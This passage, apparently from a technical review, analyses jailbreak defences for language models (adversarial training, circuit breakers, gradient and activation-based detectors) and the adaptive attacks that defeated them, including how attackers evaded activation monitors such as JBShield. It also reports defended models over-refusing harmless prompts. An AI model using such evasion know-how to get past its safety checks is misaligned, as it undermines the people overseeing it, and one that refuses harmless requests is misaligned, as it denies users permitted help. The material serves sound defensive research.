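| MixAT with WARDEN | 0% | not tested | not tested | 5% |

On Zephyr, MixAT cut the average attack success rate across GCG, the genetic AutoDAN, human-written jailbreaks and plain requests from 85.6% to 1.25%. The trained model still scored 97.5% on a set of simple harmless queries. WARDEN usually lowered the success rate further, most of all where the original method had left many attacks working.

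Some of WARDEN's gains came with more refusals. With CAPO on Zephyr, the score on harmless queries fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The learned version with CAT on Llama-3 stopped every attack, but it scored 65% on harmless queries, compared with 100% for retrained CAT.

The sample has only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the rise from 10% to 22.5% when CAT was applied to Llama-3 is a difference of five requests. An existing public CAT model for Llama-3 had a GCG success rate of 2.5%, compared with 22.5% for the retrained one, but it scored 85% on harmless queries while the retrained one scored 100%. Results can therefore differ more between two versions of the same defence on the same base model than between two different defences.

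Neither team designed an attack specifically for its own defence, and GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all predate these defences. Andriushchenko and colleagues had looked for a kind of prompt that R2D2's training had missed, but neither team did the same for its own method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving hard examples more weight does not guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those in training.

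### Why small perturbations might stop long suffixes

Fu and Wang offer a theory of why training on embeddings should help against text. They study a much simpler model, a single layer of linear attention that solves regression problems. Its prompt contains *N* worked examples and a question, and the attacker may shift the last *M* examples by a distance of up to ρ each, which stands in for adding a suffix. During training, the attacker perturbs embeddings by up to ε. They prove that the error under attack is at most a constant plus a multiple of

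$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}$$

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. If the smallest is 1 and the matrix stays the same, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves this expression, and raising it to 2 divides it by 17. Perturbing embeddings during training therefore lowers a limit on the damage that a change to the original input can do. ER-CAT's penalty comes from the same expression, which is small when the singular values are neither very large nor very small.

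The result assumes that the data are Gaussian, the weights start in a special form, training minimises an upper bound on the true adversarial loss, and the embedding has no more dimensions than the input. The expression is itself part of an upper bound, so a lower value doesn't prove that the actual error fell. The simple model also has no equivalent of refusing a harmless request, so the theory can't predict the loss of usefulness that appeared in the experiments.

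This work extends an earlier result on suffix length by Fu, Ding and Wang (2025). As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, training on adversarial suffixes protects against quadratically longer ones, so doubling the training length quadruples the protected length. As a hypothetical example, if training on 10-token suffixes protected a model against suffixes of up to 50 tokens, training on 20-token suffixes would protect it against suffixes of up to 200. This would help defenders, because short suffixes need less computation in training and attackers can always try longer ones.

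The earlier theory likewise treats a prompt as a series of worked examples and limits how far the attacker can move each one. A real token swap has no such limit, and a real attacker can also rewrite the request. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, the attacker beat adversarial training on Llama-IT by going from 100 tokens to 300, well short of a quadratic increase. The theory assumes that training solves the inner problem, whereas Kim and colleagues trained on ten fixed suffixes, so their result doesn't contradict it. But a developer can't rely on the quadratic rule without searching for new attacks during training.

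### Bigger models and bigger attack budgets

Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes within six families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found that attack success did not depend on size. It varied a great deal between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter much more than size. These models had only their developers' usual safety training, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models gain more from adversarial training. The adversarially trained chat models in the experiments above all had between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

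Kim and colleagues' measurements give an idea of the extra work for an attacker. Fine-tuning and then adversarial training raised the number of GCG steps on Llama-IT from 100 to 2,300, and each step took longer because the suffix was 15 times as long. This would matter to an attacker who wanted a separate suffix for every request, but Kim and colleagues needed only one suffix, and so one search, for the whole test set. The developer also has to train the model before knowing how large a search the attacker will run.

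### The case for training against attacks

Defenders can reply that adversarial training is the only kind of defence that includes a search for its own weaknesses before release. Perplexity filters and random prompt changes stay fixed once built. R2D2 and CAT generate attacks against the model as it trains, and developers can add newly discovered attacks to the next round. The defence is also stored in the weights, so it needs no extra model calls for each prompt, and a user who downloads the model can't simply switch it off like a filter, though they could fine-tune it away. Adversarial training is now also used against prompt injection.

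How well adversarial training works against new attacks depends on how much they differ from the attacks used in training. CAT never trains on text attacks but reduced the success of both GCG and PAIR, which suggests that it changes more than the model's response to one kind of string. R2D2 trained on GCG suffixes and improved robustness to every attack in HarmBench, though by less when the attack was unlike GCG. However, a prompt designed with R2D2's training in mind defeated it completely. For CAT, MixAT and the 2026 variants, a fair comparison would require studying each trained model to look for a prompt designed around its training, while checking that the model still answers harmless questions. Representation rerouting, another defence from 2024, is designed to depend less on the form of the attack by changing what happens inside the model when it starts to produce harmful text.

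## Circuit breakers and the attacks that re-tested them, 2024 to 2025

Adversarial training depends on which attacks the developer thinks to train against. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid that problem by training on harmful answers instead of attack prompts. An attacker can ask for the same dangerous instructions in countless ways. But Zou and colleagues reason that the model's internal state while it writes the answer doesn't depend much on which prompt it was given. They call the general idea circuit breaking and their main version of it representation rerouting. Zou and colleagues present it as a response to GCG and the jailbreaks that followed. (Andy Zou is the first author of both the GCG paper and this one.)

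### Turning harmful representations aside

Rerouting acts on the model's hidden states, which Zou and colleagues call representations. It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one with small trainable LoRA matrices added. Training uses two sets of examples, running both copies on the same text and comparing their representations.

The circuit breaker set contains harmful text. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations from UltraChat and the safe but suspicious-looking prompts from XSTest. If a model already refuses harmful requests, a harmful request puts it in a refusing state, and training would then disrupt the refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they also added refusals to the retain set.

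Write $r_0(x)$ for the frozen model's representation of a text *x*, and $r_\theta(x)$ for the trained model's. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\;\cos(r_0(x_s),\,r_\theta(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\big\|r_0(x_r)-r_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2$$

where $x_s$ comes from the circuit breaker set and $x_r$ from the retain set. At the start the two copies are identical, so the cosine is 1. It falls to 0.5 when the vectors are 60 degrees apart and to 0 when they are at right angles, where the loss stops pushing. The retain loss penalises any movement at all on ordinary text. At step *t* of *T*, the total is

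$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

so all the weight is on rerouting at first, and by the end the two losses count equally.

Refusal training teaches the model what to write when it receives a harmful request. If a prompt gets past the refusal, nothing in the training stops the model from completing the answer. Rerouting only requires that the model's internal state on harmful text have nothing in common with its original state. It doesn't specify a reply, so the model may produce nonsense instead of a polite refusal. When Zou and colleagues wrote the start of a harmful answer into Llama 3's reply, the model's representations diverged sharply from the original ones before it had generated a word of its own. The divergence began at layer 10, one of the two layers they had trained on.

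The method needs examples of the harm, but it needs no search for attacks during training and no extra computation when the model is in use. Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories and trained a model on each. Protection was strongest in the category used for training, and it carried over to other categories less well from a narrow category such as cybercrime than from a broad one such as illegal activities.

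### The original tests

Zou and colleagues tested the defence on HarmBench requests, using its classifier and checking the verdicts by hand. For comparison they included the Mistral model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG with R2D2. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama 3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
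| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilled opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
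| Embedding-space attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Altered activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The last attack in the list adds or subtracts an activation direction linked to refusal.

R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than rerouting did, as expected, but it did far worse against PAIR and prefilling. It also scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.53 for the rerouted Mistral and 7.60 for the original. Rerouting lowered Llama 3's MT-Bench score from 8.05 to 8.00. On a group of knowledge and reasoning tests, Mistral stayed at 65.4 and Llama 3 fell from 68.8 to 68.3. These losses were much smaller than those caused by adversarial training.

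The Mistral figures make the defence look slightly better than it is, because the original model complied with more than half of the plain requests. Some of the improvement came from basic safety training that Mistral had lacked. Llama 3 already refused most plain requests, so its results are better evidence of resistance to attacks.

Zou and colleagues also attacked circuit breakers on a model that accepts images. They used 1,000 steps of PGD to alter the pixels so that the model would begin its response by complying. Circuit breakers cut compliance by 84%.

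None of these attacks was new or tailored to circuit breaking. GCG, the embedding-space attack and the picture attack all searched for inputs that would make the model begin its reply by complying, and the prefilling attack supplied that beginning directly. Zou and colleagues had chosen the defence's settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Their results showed that the defence generalised to attacks it had not been trained on, but not how it would perform against attackers who had studied it.

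### A better embedding-space attack

In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler repeated the embedding-space attack with three changes. The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, so they replaced its optimiser with signed gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. They also changed the starting point of the search. These two changes raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3, without extra computation or tuning. The third change was to generate several replies for each attack instead of one, which raised the success rate to 100% on both models.

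The same attack reaches 100% on undefended models, so it can't be used to measure how much protection circuit breakers add. It is also unrealistic against a closed system, and Zou and colleagues had called it an unrealistically strong threat model when they reported the lower figures.

However, the result does count against the broader claim that circuit breaking removes a model's ability to produce harmful output, regardless of the attack. Schwinn and Geisler changed only the input, not the model's weights, so the model still had the ability to write any harmful answer their attack brought out.

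An attack that works by adjusting embedding vectors may not be possible with real text. Each position in a Llama 3 suffix can hold one of about 128,000 tokens, while an embedding vector has 4,096 numbers that an attacker can adjust continuously. Twenty such vectors have about 82,000 adjustable numbers, and almost none of their possible settings correspond to tokens. Finding out whether a working text suffix exists therefore requires searching over tokens.

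### Different openings and more refusals

Confirm Labs, the group behind fluent student-teacher red-teaming, tried this in *Breaking circuit breakers* (2024), a short investigation published days after the release of the defended models. They suspected that the defence was specialised to openings such as "Sure, here is", so they ran GCG with other target openings on one harmful task. The attack worked with the fourth opening they tried, which skipped the agreement and began with the first item of a numbered list.

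A commenter objected that Confirm Labs had chosen the opening and tested it on the same single task, which was too little evidence to call the defence moderately vulnerable. The commenter also thought a developer could easily train against additional openings, and would have counted it as a strong result if the defence only made GCG need four times as many runs per success. The Confirm Labs author replied that four tries was very few, that the number of possible openings is huge, and that no model had yet come close to resisting all of them. One success is enough to show that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how much work an attacker would need on the next request.

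Confirm Labs also attacked the model with the version of their own method that matches internal activations to those of a copy fine-tuned to comply. They report that it broke the defended model easily, even when they required the prompt to be fluent. This attack is well suited to the defence because it searches for text that restores the activations rerouting was meant to remove.

They also found that circuit breakers made Llama 3 refuse more harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, a collection of safe requests written to look unsafe, its refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the same prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 1.5%. On WildChat, which contains real user conversations, Llama 3's refusal rate rose only from 5.5% to 9%. Zou and colleagues had measured a similar change on WildChat, from 2.2% to 6.2%.

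Ordinary users would notice fewer refusals than OR-Bench measures, since few people write prompts like the ones it contains. But it tests the borderline cases where a defence is most likely to overreact. In one example, the defended model refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". The retain set includes XSTest, which contains similar prompts, but training on them evidently did not carry over to OR-Bench.

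The extra refusals may explain some of Llama 3's improvement against attacks. They can't explain all of it, because the defended model was also good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when neither contained an obviously suspicious word. The Confirm Labs researcher who broke the defence still considered it a major step forward that generalised better than most.

Zou and colleagues had also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. In their tests, attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8% of the time on average. A commenter on the Confirm Labs post reported that someone had jailbroken it in three hours.

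### Why a fixed opening is a poor target

Even without circuit breakers, a low target-forcing loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example from Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a suffix that gave the compliant opening a probability of more than 60%, which is close to ideal by GCG's own measure, but the model still finished the reply harmlessly. Geisler and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent, because improving it doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger, so even a perfect optimiser could find a useless suffix.

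Circuit breakers widen this gap because the words "Sure, here is" are not themselves harmful, and the defence acts mainly on the text that follows them. Zou and colleagues tested prefilling, which writes the opening directly into the reply and so has much the same effect as a search that drives the target-forcing loss to zero. It succeeded on only 3.3% of requests on the defended Llama 3, compared with 2.5% for GCG. A better search for the same opening would probably have gained little, so GCG's low success rate is weak evidence that no suffix could produce a full harmful answer.

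An opening that already contains part of the answer, like the one Confirm Labs found, works better because it forces the model partway into the harmful text. But the attacker still has to guess an opening that suits the model.

### Rewarding harmful answers

Geisler and colleagues removed the fixed target. Their attack looks for the prompt *x* with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

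Here *y* is a complete reply sampled from the model, and *R*(*y*) is a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for how harmful the reply is. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this expectation is the chance that the prompt produces a harmful answer, however that answer begins.

The attacker can't take an ordinary gradient of this, because sampling a reply involves discrete choices. Geisler and colleagues use REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992. It samples *K* replies and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others:

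$$\nabla \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(R(y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big)\,\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x)$$

If three replies have rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are +0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The search looks for changes to the prompt that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. The new objective is used to rank the candidates, and the rest of GCG stays the same.

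At first, a well-defended model gives almost only harmless replies, so the attack has little to compare. It therefore includes a seed answer supplied by the attacker, alongside a random reply and the model's most likely reply. Once the model has produced harmful replies, the attack also keeps the most likely of them as a target. On the undefended Llama 3, the success rate was about 35% with the seed alone or with a random reply added. Including the harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the model's most likely reply raised it to 73%.

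These are the success rates on 200 HarmBench requests, with 20-token suffixes and 500 steps for both attacks:

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, reward for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

The first column reproduces Zou and colleagues' result for ordinary GCG almost exactly. The second shows that many more requests had working suffixes, which searches using the old objective had missed.

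Geisler and colleagues then gave the attack better seeds, taken from harmful answers it had already drawn from the undefended Llama 3, and its success rate on the circuit-breaker model rose to 50%. Their abstract compares this with the original 2%, but the 50% covers only requests on which the attack had succeeded against the undefended model. Those made up 73% of the 200 requests, so the rate over the full set would be about 37% if every excluded request had failed. That is still a large increase, and an attacker can easily get such seeds when the defended model is a fine-tuned version of a public one.

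A separate experiment used AdvPrefix, a method that picks openings suited to the model under attack. With these openings, ordinary GCG reached a 14% success rate on the circuit-breaker model, while the reward-based attack reached 50%. Better openings helped GCG, but much less than removing the requirement to force a particular opening.

The circuit-breaker model often began to stutter late in its replies, so some replies that the judge counted as harmful may have been of limited use. The same HarmBench judge supplied the reward during the search and scored the final replies, so the attack could have exploited the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues checked random examples and saw no systematic problem. Their attack was also weaker than it could have been, because they ran it once per request with a limited compute budget and counted only the model's most likely reply.

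The gradient again mattered less than the objective. On the undefended Llama 3, random token swaps ranked by the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. This is consistent with Ben-Tov and Sharif's later comparison of search algorithms.

### What protection remains

Circuit breakers still help against attackers who don't adapt. Unmodified GCG almost always fails on the defended Llama 3, and human-written jailbreaks failed every time in Zou and colleagues' tests. PAIR, which doesn't need access to the model's weights, succeeded on 7.5% of requests, compared with 18.7% without the defence. Even the reward-based attack, given the same kind of seed, succeeded 23% of the time on the defended model, compared with 73% on the undefended one. In October 2025, however, Nasr and colleagues reported 100% success against circuit breakers with a reinforcement-learning attack.

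Best-of-N attacks try many randomly altered versions of a prompt until one succeeds, and they need no gradients. The number of attempts they take is another measure of how much work circuit breakers add for an attacker. John Hughes, who worked on these attacks, plotted success rate against number of attempts for Llama 3 with and without circuit breakers. Some defences only shift this curve, which multiplies the attempts needed by a constant. Hughes found that circuit breakers also changed the slope "a bit", so the extra work grows as the attacker aims for a higher success rate. He contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which adversarial training against prompts filled with many example dialogues left the slope unchanged.

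## Detectors that read the model's own gradients and activations, 2024 to 2026

Circuit breakers change the model's weights, whereas a detector only looks for signs of an attack. Perplexity filters and guard models check the text for these signs, but an attacker can hide them there. A jailbreak, however it is worded, has to turn a refusal into an answer inside the model, and that may leave traces. The model's refusals might be unusually sensitive to small changes in the prompt, or its activations might still register harm even when the model doesn't refuse.

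### Gradient Cuff

A model that samples its replies at random may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it. They estimate it by sampling *N* replies and checking each for phrases such as "I cannot":

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of refusals}}{N}$$

They noticed that attack prompts tend to have a lower refusal loss than harmless ones, and that the loss also changes more steeply around them. Sampled replies have no ordinary gradient, so Gradient Cuff adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings and sees how much the refusal rate changes:

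$$g(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{f\big(E(x)\oplus\mu u_i\big)-f\big(E(x)\big)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Here *E*(*x*) holds the prompt's embeddings, each $u_i$ is a random vector, and ⊕ means adding the same vector to every token's embedding. The paper prints the formula without 1/*P*, but the values it reports fit the average. The scale μ is 0.02. Suppose the model refuses a prompt in one of ten samples, so *f* is 0.9, and refuses a noisy version in eight of ten, so *f* is 0.2. The slope in that direction is then −0.7/0.02 = −35. For a request for a cake recipe, *f* would probably be 1 both times and the slope 0.

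The detector works in two stages. It first rejects a prompt if *f* is below 0.5, meaning the model refused more than half the samples. If the prompt passes, the detector estimates the gradient and rejects the prompt if the length of *g* exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold on harmless prompts so that the two stages together reject at most, say, 5% of them.

With *N* = *P* = 10, the full test takes 110 model queries per prompt. Running them in parallel batches kept the time to about 11 times that of an undefended query. A prompt rejected at the first stage took 2.3 times as long as an undefended query.

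Hu and colleagues tested the detector on six kinds of attack. These are the shares of prompts refused, including refusals by the model itself:

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B, Gradient Cuff | Llama-2-7B, perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B, Gradient Cuff | Vicuna-7B, perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 84.2% | 82.6% | 49.2% | 1.4% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 73.6% | 69.4% | 24.4% |
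| Base64 encoding | 80.2% | 4.0% | 100% | 43.0% |
| Average of all six attacks | 88.3% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| Harmless prompts | 2.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

A perplexity filter was better than Gradient Cuff against unmodified GCG and took hardly any extra time. Gradient Cuff did better against attacks whose text looks normal or is encoded. Its gradient stage mattered most on Vicuna, where the first stage alone rejected only 29.6% of attacks.

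The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. On Vicuna, the average rate fell from 76.7% to 25.7% when Hu and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and from 46.4% to 13.0% when they used GPT-4 as the judge.

### An attack that didn't lower the gradient enough

Hu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. Their adaptive GCG looked for suffixes that force the compliant opening both on the normal prompt and on noisy versions of it. If the model complies with all of them, the refusal loss is flat and the second stage has nothing to detect. They also adapted PAIR and TAP, which learned only whether the detector had rejected a prompt. The refusal rates were:

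| Attack | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, adaptive | Vicuna-7B, ordinary | Vicuna-7B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |

Adaptive GCG lowered the gradient's median length from 1,013 to 930 on Llama-2 and from 876 to 636 on Vicuna. Most prompts were still far above the thresholds, which were 429 for Llama-2 and 131 for Vicuna. Hu and colleagues explain that the new objective is "much harder to converge" than the original.

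The Llama-2 results suggest that the search was poor, rather than that suitable suffixes are rare. The 75th percentile of the gradient's length was 1,013 for both ordinary and adaptive GCG. That is about the largest value the formula can give with these settings, and it occurs when the model never refuses the original prompt but always refuses the noisy versions. So at least a quarter of the adaptive prompts were apparently as brittle as a prompt can be, although the search was supposed to make them withstand noise.

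One possible reason is in the published pseudocode, which adds noise without the factor of 0.02. That would make the noise 50 times as large as the detector's. The pseudocode also uses the noise only to shortlist token swaps, then chooses among them by their loss on the normal prompt. Both may be errors in the write-up. If the code did the same, the attack was barely adapted to the detector, because testing the candidates contributes more to a GCG search than the gradient does.

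The PAIR result also suggests that Gradient Cuff is not robust. PAIR halves Vicuna's refusal rate, while adaptive GCG barely changes it. A white-box attacker can also run black-box attacks such as PAIR, so adaptive GCG must be far from the best attack available. Gradient Cuff, like SmoothLLM, mostly detects brittleness, and a jailbreak that works through a role-play scenario may not be brittle. The genetic AutoDAN got past Gradient Cuff about half the time on Vicuna without any adaptation.

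### GradSafe

Gradient Cuff measures how the model's refusals respond to changes in the prompt. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) examine how training would change the model's weights. Their detector pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, as if to train the model on that exchange. Training a model to say "Sure" to a harmful request would undo some of its safety training, so they expected different harmful prompts to produce similar gradients on certain weights.

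The detector uses two harmful and two harmless prompts to choose which weights to check. It splits the gradient of Llama-2-7B into about 2.5 million rows and columns and keeps those that best separate the two kinds of prompt. It then compares a new prompt's gradient with the stored gradient from the harmful prompts on each of these rows and columns, and flags the new prompt if the average cosine similarity is above 0.25. Checking a prompt takes a single backward pass, while Gradient Cuff needs up to 110 sampled replies.

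Xie and colleagues measured performance as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. GradSafe scored 0.755 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and 0.936 on XSTest. Llama Guard, a guard model fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, scored 0.635 and 0.889. When Xie and colleagues computed GradSafe's gradients on the version of Llama-2 without safety training, its XSTest score fell to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from guessing. The signal therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

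*GradSafe* did not test its detector on GCG suffixes or against an adaptive attacker, and it acknowledges that publishing the detector could help people develop adaptive attacks. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) later ran GradSafe on GCG prompts to compare it with a new detector. GradSafe caught 97% of them on Llama-2-7B, 63% on Mistral-7B, 21% on Llama-3-8B, and none on two Vicuna models. These prompts were not optimised to evade GradSafe, so the attack that got past it on Vicuna was not an adaptive one.

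### JBShield's two concepts

JBShield uses activations instead of gradients. It assumes that a model represents an idea such as "this is harmful" as a direction in its activations, and it looks for two such directions. The "toxic" direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreak prompts from harmful requests without a jailbreak.

Zhang and colleagues compute each direction from 30 prompts of each kind. For the toxic direction, they pair harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtract the activations at the last token, and find the direction that accounts for most of the differences. They do this at the layer where the two groups are least alike. They compute the jailbreak direction the same way from jailbreak and harmful prompts, separately for each kind of attack.

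A new prompt then gets two scores:

$$s_{\text{toxic}}=\cos\big(h-\bar h_{\text{harmless}},\;v_{\text{toxic}}\big), \qquad s_{\text{jailbreak}}=\cos\big(h'-\bar h_{\text{harmful}},\;v_{\text{jailbreak}}\big)$$

Here *h* and *h*′ are the prompt's activations at the two chosen layers, the barred terms are averages over the calibration prompts, and the *v*'s are the two directions. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should have only the toxic concept, and the model can refuse it without help. When the detector flags a prompt, a second component adds some of the toxic direction to the activations and subtracts some of the jailbreak direction, so that the model refuses.

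Zhang and colleagues interpreted each direction by finding the vocabulary words closest to it. On Mistral-7B, the toxic direction was close to "caution" and "warning", both for plain harmful requests and for GCG prompts. They conclude that the model still represents jailbreak prompts as harmful, but the jailbreak concept overrides this. For PAIR, the jailbreak direction was close to "yes" and "sure", which fits this account, but for GCG it was close to "CHANT", "Subject" and "plaat", which have no obvious connection to compliance.

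JBShield's detection accuracy averaged 95% across nine attacks and five models. The second component reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. GCG remained the hardest attack to stop on Mistral-7B, where its success rate fell from 92% to 36%, and on Vicuna-7B, where it fell from 86% to 18%. On the other three models, it fell to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points.

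False alarms were a bigger problem when harmless requests were placed inside jailbreak prompts. Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request with a harmless one in 850 role-play prompts made by the genetic AutoDAN. JBShield let through 94% of the resulting prompts on Llama-3-8B, but only 19% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B.

They also tested adaptive attacks, which added terms to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept. A version based on GCG succeeded 14% of the time on Mistral-7B, at most 4% on three other models, and never on Llama-3-8B. A version based on AutoDAN reached 18% on Vicuna-7B. Each figure comes from 50 prompts.

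### Breaking JBShield in 2026

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, re-examined JBShield's zero on Llama-3-8B. They note that the JBShield paper doesn't give the exact loss used in its adaptive attack, and that no code for the attack was available. In their trials, standard GCG with its usual target didn't get past JBShield either, so they replaced the target with terms based on the model's activations.

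Their attack exploits JBShield's rule that it flags a prompt only when both scores are high. It searches for a suffix that weakens the model's tendency to refuse and lowers the toxic score, and it ignores the jailbreak score. Every suffix it found still had a high jailbreak score, but the toxic score was low enough that JBShield let the prompts through. The researchers counted a success only if the prompt evaded the detector and a separate judge found the reply harmful.

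The attack produced a suffix for 88 of 100 HarmBench requests, and 47 of those suffixes (53.4%) succeeded. Against JBShield's second component, which adjusts the activations, 30.7% of the 88 succeeded. Derya and Sunar then recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 prompts of each kind and ran a new attack on each version. The success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so the weakness didn't come from an unlucky choice of calibration prompts.

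The combined objective seems to have mattered less than they suggest. They argue that an attacker has to suppress refusal and evade the detector together. Suppressing refusal alone did fail, with a success rate of at most 6.1%. But a version that only lowered the toxic score produced 94 suffixes, half of which worked, for a success rate of 47 out of 100 overall.

Zhang and colleagues' finding that jailbreak prompts still activate the toxic concept therefore held for the attacks they studied, which were not designed to hide that activation. When an attack was designed to hide it, a search of about 40 steps was usually enough to do so.

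### RTV and the Mahalanobis distance

Derya and Sunar then built their own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's activations line up with the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. RTV takes this measurement at three layers for each of the last five tokens, giving 15 cosine similarities per prompt, whereas JBShield reads each concept at only one layer and one token.

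Harmless prompts form one cluster in these 15 numbers and plain harmful requests form another. Prompts from the attack on JBShield fell between the two, so RTV flags any prompt that is far from both clusters. It needs no examples of jailbreaks. To measure how far away a prompt is, it uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-m)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-m)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt's list of numbers, *m* is the cluster's average, and Σ is the cluster's covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance is large when *x* differs from *m* in a way that is unusual for the cluster.

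Take an invented example with only two numbers. In the harmless cluster both average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Prompt A is at (0.4, 0.4) and prompt B at (0.4, 0.0). Both are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense. Each of their numbers is two standard deviations out, so with two variables the formula becomes

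$$d_A=\sqrt{\frac{2^2-2(0.8)(2)(2)+2^2}{1-0.8^2}}\approx 2.1, \qquad d_B=\sqrt{\frac{2^2+2(0.8)(2)(2)+2^2}{1-0.8^2}}\approx 6.3$$

Prompt A is a slightly extreme case of a normal pattern, while Prompt B breaks the pattern because one number is high and the other is low. RTV computes the distance to each cluster and keeps the smaller distance. Its threshold in the main experiment was about 4.7. If the harmful cluster were further away, a threshold like that would pass A and flag B.

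With its threshold set to allow about 5% false alarms, RTV flagged all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, although Derya and Sunar had designed RTV after studying that attack. Among the nine older attacks in JBShield's test suite, RTV flagged every prompt from five, but only 88% of GCG prompts, 72% of prompts from the genetic AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR. JBShield had flagged 98%, 97% and 77% of these on the same model, though it had been calibrated on examples of each attack.

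The adaptive test gave the attacker full knowledge of RTV and up to 600 steps per request. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. The paper's explanation is that the attacker's goals conflict, because suppressing refusal supposedly moves the activations away from the harmless cluster.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 7%. First, the printed objective includes a term for evading RTV that gets smaller as the prompt moves away from the harmless cluster, so minimising it would make evasion harder. The error may be only in the paper, but the figure is unconfirmed until someone checks the code. Second, the supposed conflict between looking harmless and avoiding a refusal is doubtful, because the model answers harmless prompts. In Derya and Sunar's measurements, the attacked prompts lay between the harmful and harmless clusters.

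### What a second constraint costs the attacker

An attacker can optimise against any of these detectors. JBShield and RTV compute their scores from the activations with differentiable formulas, so an attacker who has the weights can add the score to the loss, as Jain and colleagues did with perplexity. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work in which attackers evaded activation monitors this way, including monitors that used the Mahalanobis distance. Gradient Cuff's score isn't differentiable, but an attacker can use a differentiable stand-in or a gradient-free search, as with SmoothLLM.

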